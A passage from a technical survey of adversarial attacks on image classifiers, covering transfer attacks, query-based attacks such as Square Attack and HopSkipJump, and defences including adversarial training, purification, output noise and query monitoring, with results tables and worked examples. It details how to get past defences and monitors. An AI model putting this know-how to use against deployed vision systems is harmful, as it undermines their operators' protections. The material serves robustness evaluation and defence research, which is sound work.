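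In a two-pixel example, both pixels start at 0.5, the budget is ε = 0.1, and the attack takes two steps of 0.05. The first gradient is (0.6, 0.2). Its absolute values add up to 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 gives g₁ = (0.75, 0.25). Both signs are positive, so the image moves to (0.55, 0.55). The second gradient is (4, −1), which becomes (0.8, −0.2) after division by 5. Adding g₁ gives g₂ = (1.55, 0.05). Both signs are still positive, so the image ends at (0.60, 0.60).

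The ordinary iterative attack, I-FGSM, would have followed the minus sign and returned the second pixel to 0.50, where it started. Without the division, the large second gradient would have outweighed the first and also returned the pixel to 0.50. Dong and colleagues confirmed that MI-FGSM's direction changes less from step to step. They mention that it also produces longer perturbations within the same per-pixel limit. In the example, the Euclidean length is 0.14 instead of 0.10, so some of the improvement may come from using more of the allowed perturbation.

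On 1,000 images that all the tested networks classified correctly, with ε = 16/255 and Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the undefended Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. Against the defended networks v3-ens3, v3-ens4 and IncRes-ens, MI-FGSM succeeded on only 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8% of images, about twice I-FGSM's rate.

### Several surrogates at once

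An adversarial example that fools several different networks probably exploits something they share, and is more likely to fool another one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced this idea in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They found that targeted examples made with earlier methods almost never caused another network to predict the chosen class, whereas many of those made on an ensemble of networks did.

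The attacker has to combine the surrogates' outputs into one loss, and can average their probabilities, logits or losses. Dong and colleagues compared these options by crafting adversarial images on three undefended networks and testing them on a fourth. With Inception v3 as the target, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of images when it averaged logits, 83.3% with probabilities and 81.9% with losses. Averaging logits also worked best on the other three targets.

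A two-class example suggests why. Suppose the true class leads by 6 logits on one surrogate, for a probability of 99.8%, and trails by 2 logits on a second, already fooled surrogate, for a probability of 12%. If the attack averages the losses, a change in the second surrogate's logits gets about 350 times as much weight as the same change in the first's, so the attack concentrates on the network it has already fooled. Averaging probabilities lowers the ratio to about 40. Averaging logits weights both surrogates equally, so the attack keeps working on the one it has not yet fooled.

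For targeted attacks, averaging losses has the opposite effect. It gives the most weight to surrogates that do not yet predict the chosen class, because their loss is high. This fits a finding by FatFingers, the team that came third in the competition's targeted track, that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities.

All three methods usually give the surrogates equal weight. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, criticise this because the surrogates' gradients can differ so much that the attack settles on a poor solution. Their method reduces this variation during the attack.

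Dong and colleagues attacked each defended network using four undefended networks and the other two defended ones as surrogates. MI-FGSM's success rates rose to 37.6% on v3-ens3, 40.3% on v3-ens4 and 23.3% on IncRes-ens. This attacker knew what kind of defence the target had and had access to two networks trained with it. The competition entry included all three defended networks among its eight surrogates, so its attack on IncRes-ens was white-box.

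### Random resizing as an attack

In 2018, the team behind the resizing and padding defence used the same transformation for an attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, compare an attack that fails to transfer with a network that has memorised its training images. Developers prevent memorisation by training on randomly altered copies, and the diverse inputs method (DIM) does the same for an attack. At each step, it resizes and pads the current image with probability p before computing the gradient:

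xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, T(xₜ; p), y)) )

T is the random transformation and Π keeps the result within the budget. The transformation affects only the gradient, so the final adversarial image has its normal size and no border. An attacker can also use momentum by adding the gradient of the transformed image to MI-FGSM's running sum. Sangxia Huang, the runner-up in both attack tracks of the competition, had already used random distortions with an ensemble.

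The table compares success rates, in percent, from the two papers. "Six others" means the four undefended networks and the two defended ones that were not the target.

| Study | Surrogate | Attack | ε | v3-ens3 | v3-ens4 | IncRes-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Inception v3 | MI-FGSM | 15/255 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
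| Xie and colleagues | Inception v3 | DIM with momentum | 15/255 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | Six others | MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 23.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | Six others | MI-FGSM | 15/255 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 15.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Six others | DIM with momentum | 15/255 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.4 |

In Xie and colleagues' tests, DIM raised success rates by half or more, and more than doubled them on IncRes-ens with six surrogates. But their rates for MI-FGSM are well below Dong and colleagues'. Their slightly smaller budget explains little of this gap, because success rates grew roughly in proportion to ε. The two studies also used different images and step sizes. Comparing DIM's 14.3% with the earlier 15.1% would wrongly suggest that DIM made no difference.

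Xie and colleagues also repeated part of the competition and reported an average success rate of 73.0% for DIM with momentum, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM. Three of the six targets in this average were also surrogates, and both attacks fooled those on more than 90% of images. Against the three top defences alone, DIM with momentum averaged 51.4% and MI-FGSM 35.7%. The improvement was 24 points against random resizing and padding, the transformation DIM imitates, and 18 points against Anil Thomas's entry, which transforms images differently. HGD remained the hardest to fool, with a success rate of 20.0% for DIM with momentum.

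### Smoothing the gradient

The translation-invariant method (TIM) made the largest difference to these defences. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, compared maps of the image regions that networks rely on. The undefended networks had similar maps, while those of the defended models differed. A perturbation fitted to an undefended surrogate may therefore concentrate on the wrong places for a defended target. To make it less specific, they look for a perturbation that still works when the image is shifted by a few pixels:

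maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · L(θ, Tᵢⱼ(x′), y), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and wᵢⱼ gives larger shifts less weight. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way would require 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step. Dong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a small shift hardly changes what the network computes. They found that the loss of four networks did vary smoothly for shifts of up to 10 pixels. The gradient of a shifted image is then roughly the gradient of the original. Moving it back into place for each shift and averaging the results is the same as blurring one gradient with a kernel W, a grid of the weights. Combined with FGSM, the attack is

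x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 2, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle value becomes 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the attack now brightens that pixel along with its neighbours. The perturbation has broader patches and less fine noise. MI-FGSM and DIM can use the same blurred gradient at every step.

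Dong and colleagues attacked eight defences at ε = 16/255, using 1,000 images from the competition. They used four undefended surrogates: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The table gives success rates as the percentage of adversarial images that each defence misclassified.

| Defence | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with TIM | DIM | DIM with TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3-ens3 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
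| v3-ens4 | 48.3 | 74.4 | 63.3 | 82.7 |
| IncRes-ens | 32.8 | 69.6 | 45.9 | 78.0 |
| HGD | 38.6 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression | 67.7 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Total variance minimisation (smoothing) | 50.1 | 72.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 |
| Anil Thomas's entry | 43.9 | 71.4 | 63.7 | 83.1 |

DIM with TIM averaged a success rate of 82%, compared with 62% for DIM alone. With only Inception v3 as the surrogate, DIM with TIM reached 46.9% on v3-ens3, 47.1% on v3-ens4, 37.4% on IncRes-ens and 38.3% on HGD, so the ensemble of surrogates accounted for much of the result. The surrogates were undefended models, but the researchers chose the 15 × 15 kernel after testing different sizes on five of the eight defences. This probably mattered little, since the success rates were stable above that size.

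TIM should help less against undefended networks because, as Dong and colleagues' maps show, these networks rely on similar parts of the image. A perturbation fitted closely to one of them already suits another, and blurring can remove detail that would have transferred. Dong and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 kernel for undefended targets and found an improvement in most cases, whereas TIM raised the success rate against every defence in the table.

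Another explanation is that the kernel replaces fine noise with broader patches, which should survive these defences better. HGD learned to remove the noisy perturbations that FGSM and I-FGSM produce, and resizing or smoothing an image also weakens fine noise. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, TIM raised FGSM's success against HGD from 2.1% to 18.4%. The results for JPEG compression fit this explanation less well, because JPEG also discards fine detail but TIM helped least there. However, DIM's success rate against JPEG was already high, which left little room for improvement. The tests do not distinguish between the two explanations.

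### Later attacks on the same networks

These defences are no longer the strongest available. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that the baseline it set out to improve, a momentum attack with several input transformations and four undefended surrogates, fooled v3-ens3, v3-ens4 and IncRes-ens on 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of images. Researchers still build on the attack methods, however. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) starts from MI-FGSM and seven later momentum attacks.

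A high success rate against the 2017 defences is therefore weak evidence that an attack would defeat a more recent defence. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, CDTP easily beat HGD but did much worse against an adversarially trained network.

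## Query attacks on adversarially trained, randomised and monitored models

Teams in the 2017 competition could not query the defences, so they could not check whether an adversarial image worked. A query attacker can test each change on the target and use the result to choose the next one. This attacker doesn't need a surrogate, but may need anywhere from one to a million queries per image.

### Estimating a gradient from score differences

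ZOO, an early attack that uses the target's scores, estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the full gradient would take 301,056 queries, two per value.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a cheaper method based on natural evolutionary strategies (NES). The attacker draws m random directions u₁, …, uₘ, each of which changes all the pixels at once. For each direction, the attacker queries the target at a small distance σ on either side of the image. The estimated gradient is

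g = (1 / 2mσ) · Σᵢ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The gradient estimate g weights each direction in proportion to how much the loss changes along it. The attacker then takes a PGD step using g instead of the true gradient.

The example is again the three-pixel model with weights (2, −3, 1) and the image (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), now with σ = 0.1. Along u₁ = (1, 0.5, −1), the two queries give losses of 0.493 and 0.455, and their difference divided by 2σ is 0.19. Along u₂ = (−1, 1, −0.5), the losses are 0.718 and 0.300, which gives 2.09. Multiplying each direction by its quotient and averaging the results gives g = (−0.95, 1.09, −0.62). The true gradient is (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), so all three signs are right after four queries, whereas changing one pixel at a time would have taken six.

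The saving is much larger for a photograph, but so is the error, because a few dozen random directions capture only a small part of a gradient with 150,528 entries. The attacker can still use a rough estimate as long as most steps raise the loss.

Score differences also share a weakness of exact gradients. In the earlier defensive distillation example, the loss was practically zero everywhere near the image, so both queries would return the same number and the estimated gradient would be zero.

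### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack to work without gradients or estimates of them. The aim is to reduce the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, until it is negative. With a per-pixel limit of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by ε at random.
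2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original image.
3. The attacker queries the target, keeps the square if the margin has shrunk and otherwise undoes the change.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

On an image 224 pixels wide, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the squares' area eight times, and the last squares are 3 pixels wide.

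Almost every pixel differs from the original by the full ε throughout the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful perturbations usually have this form, so testing smaller changes would waste queries. They chose squares because convolutional networks first process an image with small square filters, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square fully contains the most filter positions. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

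The table shows untargeted attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), with at most 10,000 queries per image. Bandits estimates gradients using low-dimensional noise, and SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates gradient signs. Success rates are in percent, and query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3, success | Queries | ResNet-50, success | Queries | VGG-16, success | Queries |
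|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6 | 957 | 98.6 | 727 | 98.0 | 394 |
| SignHunter | 99.0 | 471 | 99.9 | 129 | 99.7 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7 | 197 | 100.0 | 73 | 100.0 | 31 |

The median for Square Attack on VGG-16 was a single query, so for at least half of the images the random stripes were enough.

Adversarially trained models were far more resistant. Square Attack reached an error rate of 11.75% on the MNIST challenge network, using up to 20,000 queries in each of 50 runs, or as many as a million per image. The network still classified most images correctly. The ImageNet and MNIST tests used different data and budgets, so their query counts are not directly comparable.

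Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and an altered version of it. Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier attack.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image, such as the original with heavy noise added. At each step, it tries a random change that also brings the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps the change if the model still misclassifies the result.

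The Boundary Attack can find perturbations about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but it needs many queries. Each rejected proposal costs a query and leaves the image where it was. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate the direction of the gradient. Each round of their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker uses binary search between the misclassified image and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
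2. The attacker queries the target at many points a tiny distance δ away from it, in random directions u₁, …, u_B.
3. The attacker averages the directions, counting those that still give a wrong answer as positive and the others as negative.
4. The attacker moves the image in the average direction, halving the step until the target misclassifies the result. The next round starts from there.

With φ equal to +1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, the estimate in step 3 is

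g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

The method works only close to the boundary, because elsewhere all the points would get the same label. Chen and colleagues also subtract the average of φ from each answer, which reduces the error when most of the points fall on one side.

In the three-pixel model, the point (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) lies exactly on the boundary, because its score is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0. The directions (1, 0.5, −1) and (−1, 1, −0.5) both lower the score and so lead to the wrong class. With labels, both count equally, and their average is (0, 0.75, −0.75), which gives no sign for the first pixel. The score-based estimate got all three signs right from the same two directions because it gave the second about eleven times as much weight. A third direction, (0.5, −1, −1), leads to the right class, so it is negated before averaging. The average of all three is (−0.17, 0.83, −0.17), which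 has the correct signs.

The attack uses 100 directions in its first round and gradually more in later ones. On a CIFAR-10 image, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

A label-only attacker starts with a misclassified image, so the attack is judged by how close that image gets to the original. The table compares the two attacks on undefended ResNets by the largest change to any pixel value, taking the median over all test images. For comparison, 8/255 is about 0.031 and 16/255 is about 0.063.

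| Data and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 0.379 | 0.289 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
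| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

In the untargeted test on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of the images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries for the same result. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult, with a median change above 16/255 after 20,000 queries.

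Chen and colleagues also tested defended MNIST networks, with the usual limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. Against a network with defensive distillation, the HopSkipJump attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. The vanishing gradients caused by distillation hardly affected the attack, because it uses only the network's output labels.

Chen and colleagues tested a query attack on a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. With 50,000 queries, it succeeded on only 11.0% of images, compared with 7.4% for the basic iterative method, which had access to the gradients. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 87.58%, slightly below the 88.00% for the best white-box entry on the MNIST challenge's leaderboard. However, the leaderboard uses 10,000 images, and Chen and colleagues used 1,000 in their other MNIST tests. If they also used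 1,000 here, chance alone could explain a difference this small.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest at NeurIPS 2018 in which label-only attackers competed against defended models. The attackers could send up to 1,000 queries per image.

The contest used images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes and set no fixed perturbation budget. The organisers scored an attack by the median Euclidean distance between the original images and the adversarial images it produced against the five best defences. To score a defence, they took the distance from each original to the closest adversarial image found by any of the five best attacks, and then the median of those distances. Unlike in the 2017 ranking, weak attacks could not improve a defence's score.

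The contest ran from July to November and received more than 3,000 submissions. The defence track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted track 63. The final round used 500 secret images.

Most of the leading attacks combined queries with transfer. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, crafted perturbations on 11 surrogates, some of them adversarially trained. They used queries to find how far they had to move along each perturbation before the target's prediction changed, then refined the best result with the Boundary Attack. A team from Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the targeted track with adversarially trained surrogates and used queries mainly to choose among the resulting images.

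Two other teams improved the random search. Yinpeng Dong, who co-developed MI-FGSM, and Shuyu Cheng came second in the untargeted track. They drew noise on a 10 × 10 grid and enlarged it to cover the middle of the image, which reduced the number of values to search from 12,288 to 300. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, second in the targeted track, used smooth noise because the denoisers and random transformations of 2017 mostly removed fine detail. They also steered the search slightly towards the gradient of a surrogate model.

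Brendel and colleagues report that the winning attacks, with 1,000 queries, came much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the organisers' baselines had. Even Cheng and Dong started from a transferred image, so the contest shows what a few queries can add to a surrogate. It is less informative about attackers without a surrogate.

All three leading defences used adversarial training. The winner, again the team from Petuum and Carnegie Mellon, combined three networks trained with TRADES. These defences clearly beat the baselines against attackers limited to 1,000 label queries, but only a small part of the improvement remained when the organisers attacked them with gradients, as an attacker who obtained the model could.

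### Why AutoAttack includes a black-box attack

Like a transfer attack, a query attack that beats a white-box attack on the same model is a sign of gradient masking.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST challenge network with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 2.5. Mądry and colleagues had trained the network to resist a different kind of perturbation, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack with at most 10,000 queries reduced it to 2.4%. SignHunter, another query attack, left accuracy at 94.9%. It searches only perturbations that change every pixel by the same small amount, which work poorly under a Euclidean limit.

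Logit squeezing is a defence that keeps a network's raw class scores small. On MNIST, one run of PGD reduced the defended network's accuracy to 70.6%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.6%. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce accuracy to 5.0%.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks in a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, and the third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all four attacks. The combination helps because some defences defeat one kind of attack almost completely, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. None of the four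 needs tuning, so researchers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another, each only on the images that withstood the previous ones, with Square Attack last. If Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

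They added this warning because of one CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, the accuracy fell to 7.40%.

In 2021, the leaderboard for per-pixel perturbations listed 63 CIFAR-10 models, tested at ε = 8/255, and 6 ImageNet models, tested at 4/255. All the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues plotted had robust accuracy below 70%. The best were still trained with variants of PGD adversarial training, often on additional data, and they classified ordinary images less accurately than undefended networks.

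RobustBench mainly measures white-box robustness, since Square Attack runs only on the images that three gradient-based attacks have failed on. Attackers limited to queries are usually less successful. Croce and colleagues note, for example, that RayS, a label-only attack by Chen and Gu, tends to leave defended models with higher accuracy than even the defences' own papers reported. An operator can therefore treat a RobustBench score as a fairly cautious estimate of robustness to a query attacker with the same perturbation budget, as long as the warning has not appeared.

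### Reinforcement learning as a defence

A defence published in June 2026 shows why the comparison with black-box attacks still matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) train an image classifier by trial and error. The network picks a class for each training image and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Half the time, the training procedure replaces the network's choice with a random class.

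On CIFAR-10, a small network trained in this way was 55.77% accurate under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. The perturbations could have a Euclidean length of up to 7.0, which is 14 times RobustBench's Euclidean limit for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of the maximum length, spread evenly, would change every pixel value by about 32/255. Accuracy above 50% under perturbations this large is suspicious in itself, because the best adversarially trained models are not known to withstand anything close to this size.

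Other attacks removed most of the apparent advantage. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent. "Adversarial" means the researchers also used adversarial training. The transfer attacks used PGD images made on the ordinary network. The AutoAttack column seems to show the accuracy after all four attacks, since the reported accuracy never rises from one attack to the next.

| Training | PGD on the model itself | Transfer from the ordinary network | AutoAttack, including Square Attack |
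|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00 | 5.81 | 11.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.77 | 8.29 | 11.96 |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 4.96 | 9.53 | 19.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 48.63 | 30.88 | 32.41 |

The AutoAttack figures are not comparable with the PGD column or with RobustBench. Undefended networks usually lose nearly all their accuracy at 8/255, so the 11.6% for the ordinary network suggests that the attack used a smaller perturbation budget.

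Reinforcement learning alone made almost no difference under AutoAttack. The transfer attack, which did not use the defended model's gradients, was also far more effective than PGD computed on the model itself. Zou and colleagues conclude that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but does not remove them. They also measured the cause. Successive PGD steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network but about −0.2 on the network trained by reinforcement learning, so each step on the latter tended to undo part of the last. Its gradients were also only about a sixth as large.

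Zou and colleagues recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training, and this version had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. But it shows the same warning sign. Its accuracy was 48.63% under PGD run on the model itself, but only 22.56% on images transferred from the ordinary adversarially trained network. Square Attack also lowered its accuracy from 35.4% to 32.41% after the gradient-based attacks had finished, a drop many times larger than the 0.2 points that trigger RobustBench's warning. Square Attack lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the other three networks too, so this second sign is not specific to reinforcement learning. Running Square Attack with many restarts, as Croce and colleagues did, would show how much of the remaining advantage is real.

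### Random noise in inputs and outputs

*Output Randomization* (2021) proposes defending against query attacks by adding random noise to the model's outputs. The noise can disrupt an attacker's gradient estimates, which depend on small differences between scores. It affects ordinary users less because they mostly need only the top-scoring class.

In the three-pixel example, the losses along u₁ were 0.493 and 0.455, a difference of 0.038. Suppose noise in the scores adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each computed loss. The measured difference then has the wrong sign about 30% of the time. The model would still almost always label the original image correctly, because the image's loss of 0.47 is more than four standard deviations below 0.69, where the class changes.

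The attacker can respond by sending each query several times and averaging the answers. Averaging 25 answers reduces the noise to a fifth, and the sign is then wrong less than 1% of the time, but the attack needs 25 times as many queries. The attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the labels, as HopSkipJump does. Output noise that leaves the labels unchanged therefore cannot protect a model better than withholding the scores.

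Noise in the input can change the labels too, especially near the boundary, where HopSkipJump sends most of its queries. Chen and colleagues tested region-based classification, which, like randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over random points around the input. The attack was unstable at first because the binary search could not reliably locate the boundary. After the researchers made the search less precise, the attack succeeded with 2,000 queries on 82% of MNIST images at a limit of 0.3 per pixel. At a Euclidean limit of 3.0 it succeeded on 93%, about the same as the 91% on the distilled network. The noise slowed the attack slightly. The majority vote may have helped the attacker, because it averages out much of the randomness that the defence adds.

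The main public tests provide little evidence about noise as a defence. The 2018 challenge required every model to return the same output for the same image, and RobustBench also excludes randomised models. Croce and colleagues explain that randomness makes both exact and estimated gradients unreliable, so standard attacks fail more often even when the model is not much more robust. The exclusion also covers diffusion purification, which adds random noise to every image.

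### Monitoring for runs of similar queries

The attacks in this section are recognisable because they send many nearly identical queries. In every round, the Euclidean version of HopSkipJump sends at least 100 near-copies of the current image, each at a distance δ from it. This δ is the current image's distance from the original divided by the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 2, δ is 2/3,072, or less than 0.001. Successive queries in Square Attack differ by little more than one or two squares.

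A limit on the number of queries would give much less protection. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, 50,000 queries take about 28 minutes. A monitor could block the account long before then, and Chen and colleagues expected monitoring to filter out attacks that need many queries.

Neither the 2018 challenge nor RobustBench measures the protection that monitoring provides. The challenge required models to treat each image separately and keep no memory of earlier ones, and RobustBench evaluates the classifier alone. Adaptive attackers have defeated published monitors.

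A monitor also needs enough queries to recognise a pattern. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries against the undefended ResNet-50 and one against VGG-16, so for many images it would finish before many similar queries had accumulated. Monitoring is more promising for adversarially trained models, which usually take far more queries to attack. To hinder label-only attackers, Chen and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" class for inputs on which the model has low confidence. This would widen the boundary that HopSkipJump has to locate, much as Buffer Zones does when its networks disagree, but they did not test it.

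## Many transfer attacks tested on the same five defences

An attacker who relies on transfer must choose a method without trying it on the target. Published success rates are a poor guide, because studies use different images, surrogates and settings, so the same attack can have quite different rates across them. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that runs more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions.

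The benchmark uses 1,000 images with ImageNet classes, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels. The surrogate is usually an undefended ResNet-50, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Most untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks take 300. Methods that alter only the input, the loss or the surrogate generally use MI-FGSM for the steps. The targets are four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four vision transformers and five defences.

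### The five defences

Three of the defences are an adversarially trained network, HGD and randomised smoothing. For the first, Wang and colleagues cite *Fast is better than free* (Wong and Rice, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues had shown that an attack with a random first step gets past single-step adversarial training. Wong and Rice added a random step before each FGSM step in training, and found that this worked as well as training with PGD. Their ImageNet network took 12 hours to train and kept 43% accuracy at ε = 2/255. The benchmark lets attackers change each pixel by up to eight times as much.

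The fourth defence, neural representation purification (NRP), comes from Naseer and colleagues, who also developed CDTP. It places a purifier, a network that outputs a cleaned version of an image, in front of the classifier. To create training images, the defender perturbs images so as to change a fixed network's features as much as possible, which requires no labels. The purifier then learns to reconstruct the original image from the perturbed one. Its training penalises differences in both pixels and features, and a discriminator penalises results that look unnatural. NRP aims to remove perturbations from unseen attacks too, so it trains on perturbations of general features, whereas HGD's denoiser learned from perturbations made to fool particular classifiers.

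DiffPure is a form of diffusion purification. Before the diffusion model cleans the image x′, DiffPure mixes it with random noise z:

x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

The noise increases as a decreases. With a = 0.8 and pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. A perturbation of 16/255 shifts a pixel by only 0.11 on this scale, so the noise easily hides the change to any single pixel.

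Broad perturbations are harder to mask with noise. If the attacker shifts all the pixels in a 7 × 7 patch in the same direction, the average shift is still 0.11, while the average noise over the 49 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.06. The diffusion model may then preserve the shift as part of the picture. The benchmark results fit this explanation. MI-FGSM and TIM, which blurs the gradient, both succeed on 57.9% of images against the undefended VGG-16, but against DiffPure, MI-FGSM succeeds on 13.3% and TIM on 32.3%.

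### Averaging gradients around the image

Several of the better attacks use gradients from neighbouring images as well as the current one. Variance tuning, published in 2021, measures how the average gradient around an image differs from the gradient at the image itself. Writing L(x) for the surrogate's loss on image x, this difference is

V(x) = average of ∇L(x + r) over random shifts r, minus ∇L(x)

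The attacker adds V(x) to ∇L(x) before updating MI-FGSM's running sum of gradients. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the two ∇L(x) terms cancel, leaving only the neighbourhood's average gradient. If a pixel's gradient is −1 at the image and 2, 1, 3 and 2 at four neighbours, V is 3 and the tuned gradient is 2. The attacker therefore brightens the pixel, whereas MI-FGSM's latest gradient would have pushed towards darkening it.

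Nesterov steps change where the attacker computes the gradient. The running sum g will carry the image in a known direction, so the attacker evaluates the loss slightly ahead of the current image:

gradient used = ∇L(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ)

Here α is the step size and μ the decay factor. If the loss is about to start falling in that direction, the attacker finds out one step earlier. VNI-FGSM combines this with variance tuning, but the benchmark lists the two techniques separately. Nesterov steps raise MI-FGSM's success rate from 57.9% to 66.5% on VGG-16 but only from 14.5% to 15.4% on ViT, a vision transformer. Variance tuning raises the rates to 70.8% and 31.9%, so averaging over neighbours helps much more than Nesterov steps when the target differs greatly from the surrogate.

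### Flat maxima

An attacker may also look for an image where the loss is high and stays high nearby. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks along some direction, a sharp one with a height of 5 and a flat one with a height of 4:

sharp: 5 − 400d²  flat: 4 − 10d²

where d is the distance from the top. Ordinary gradient ascent might choose the sharp peak because it is higher. If the target's peaks lie 0.1 away from the surrogate's, however, an image at the top of the surrogate's sharp peak has a loss of only 1 on the target, compared with 3.9 for the flat peak.

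PGN, introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), penalises steep slopes. It maximises

L(x′) − λ · ‖∇L(xᵢ)‖₂

where xᵢ is a random point near the adversarial image x′ and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Following this objective exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. PGN estimates them from two ordinary gradients. Let g be the gradient at xᵢ and g₋ the gradient a short distance h downhill. The length of the gradient then changes at a rate of roughly (g − g₋)/h, and if the attacker evaluates both parts of the objective at xᵢ, the direction to follow is

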